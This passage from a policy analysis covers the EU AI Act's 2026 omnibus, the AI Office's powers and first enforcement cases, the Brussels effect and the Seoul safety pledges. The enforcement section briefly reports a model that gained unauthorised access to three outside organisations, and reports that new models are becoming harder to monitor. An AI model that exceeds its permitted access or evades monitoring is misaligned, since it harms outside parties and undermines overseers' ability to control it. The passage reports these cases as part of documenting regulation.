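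The omnibus postponed those requirements by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in fields such as hiring, education and migration. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Some delay was hard to avoid because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to those standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

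The dispute over factory machines and other products is a good example of the national route. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes how Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed German industry and personally lobbied the Commission and other governments, against the wishes of his coalition partner. France and Italy moved towards his position. Parliament had wanted to exempt all twelve product sectors, but in the end only machinery was exempted from the Act's direct requirements. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls even that exemption dangerous in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026).

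Advocates did win a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added it after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced huge numbers of such images, and it took effect on 2 December 2026 (EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026)). Caroli reports that left-wing members of Parliament had used their bargaining power on this ban, trusting national governments to resist the product exemptions, and that Merz's campaign nearly proved them wrong.

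*AI Omnibus*, by the civic freedoms nonprofit ECNL, argues that the Commission skipped a proper impact assessment and public consultation. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum that includes civil society, but the Commission wrote the amendments before setting up the Forum. The Forum has since started work, too late to affect the amendments, and held its second meeting in November 2026. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) describes "significant setbacks" for consumers but welcomes the surviving rules on credit scoring and insurance.

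The omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place (DLA Piper, 2026). Those duties had already applied for almost a year, and companies had a finished Code to follow, while the high-risk rules had not begun to apply and still lacked standards. Colorado's legislature likewise postponed and then replaced requirements that had never taken effect. The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, giving it sole charge of most products built on their maker's own model, such as ChatGPT, and the power to inspect companies' premises.

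### Five years to the first penalty powers

The AI Act is by far the slowest of the AI laws in this comparison, but the omnibus shows that EU institutions can pass a law in eight months when a deadline forces them to.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | |
| Negotiators agree on the model rules | 8 December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
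| Duties on new models begin | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can investigate and fine | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Models released before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 | 6 years 3 months |

SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was introduced. But the EU started legislating almost three years before SB 1047 was introduced, and its rules for AI models took effect five months before California's.

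The EU's penalties are much larger than any US state's. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million for a breach that might cost it $1 million in California. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

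The AI Office has a small staff for the powers it holds. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. California's air regulator has well over a thousand, although it supervises many more companies and products. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, worked on the Act for The Future Society. Advocates with technical knowledge can thus keep influencing a law long after it passes.

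National regulators have been slower to organise. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had named their main contact point for the Act, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay weakens the rules on high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly enforce, but has little effect on the rules for AI models.

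### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October the office had also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

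In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which helped get the model rules into the Act.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, while California's officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better than SB 53's four kinds of incident do. But Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

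Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the attack, because the models were experimental and the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Commission could argue that a company with systemic-risk models already on the European market has a continuing duty to manage its risks. But the exemption's wording favours the company, at least for a model it had not yet released. California has a clearer claim, because OpenAI is based there.

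Advocates have moved from writing the rules to pushing for their enforcement. Before August, researchers and civil society groups urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to enforce them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the small enforcement staff to concentrate on the few most capable developers. In November, The Future Society and two other groups asked EU leaders to be ready to use every power up to fines and market removal. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about themselves, such as their use of computing power.

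The Commission appears not to have fined any model provider so far. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from von der Leyen's party, has said that enforcement falls short of what he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times called the Act a cautionary tale, citing delays, tight budgets and fears about competitiveness. Four months is too short to judge an enforcement office, but the Hugging Face case would have been a good opportunity for the office to show what its new powers can do.

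### Whether EU rules change conduct worldwide

In 2012 the law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' tendency to follow EU rules everywhere, which is the California effect on a larger scale.

The effect is only partial for frontier developers. A European duty to test a model benefits its users everywhere, but a company can easily release a model in some countries and not others. Since 2024, Meta has withheld some of its image-handling models from European users, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mostly about data protection law, but it could also withhold models over the AI Act.

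The list of signatories is weaker evidence for the Brussels effect than it appears, even though five of the six companies that Soares names are American. The drafters borrowed heavily from what the companies were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023 and Google did so in May 2024, long before the Code existed. Better evidence would be conduct that the companies had not chosen for themselves, such as using outside evaluators for every major model or reporting incidents within days. OpenAI's notice to the EU is one example. The Midas Project's charge about missing risk assessments for OpenAI's Astra models is evidence against the effect, though the AI Office may have received documents that the public has not.

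Other governments have copied the EU less than its supporters hoped. CSIS finds that American state laws share the EU's basic approach of safety frameworks, risk assessment and precautions, but that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm. The states took their threshold of 10^26 operations from a 2023 order by President Joe Biden, and South Korea's AI law uses the same number for its safety duties. CSIS describes governments and companies as influencing one another, which fits the dates better than the idea that rules spread from Brussels.

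The EU rules probably make it harder for American developers to abandon their promises, because a company that drops its framework now risks a large fine in Europe. The rules also cover companies that SB 53 exempts, since the systemic-risk duties don't depend on revenue. A Chinese developer that offers a powerful model for download in Europe is legally covered too, though the rules may be hard to enforce if it has no European office to inspect or bank account to seize.

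### Pledges without a law

International summits have produced commitments faster than any legislature. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. CSIS counts 20 signatories to these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the Chinese developer Zhipu and companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which are beyond the practical reach of California and, to a lesser extent, the EU.

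The promise not to develop a model at all goes further than anything in SB 53, but nobody can enforce it. A company that breaks it pays no fine, and the commitments don't protect whistleblowers. By the deadline in Paris, xAI had published only a draft, and it later missed its own deadline for the final version. Meta signed in Seoul but then refused to sign the EU's Code, which a regulator that can issue fines would use to judge its conduct.

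The pledges may still have made legislation easier. Companies that had agreed to write frameworks in 2024 had less reason to fight laws requiring them in 2025, and legislators could describe those laws as enforcing the industry's own promises. A pledge is therefore more useful to advocates if it is specific enough to become a clause in a bill.

Later summits were less useful for this, because their organisers focused more on investment and adoption than on safety. The EU now supports a plan led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it. Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation. After the November elections, von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time.
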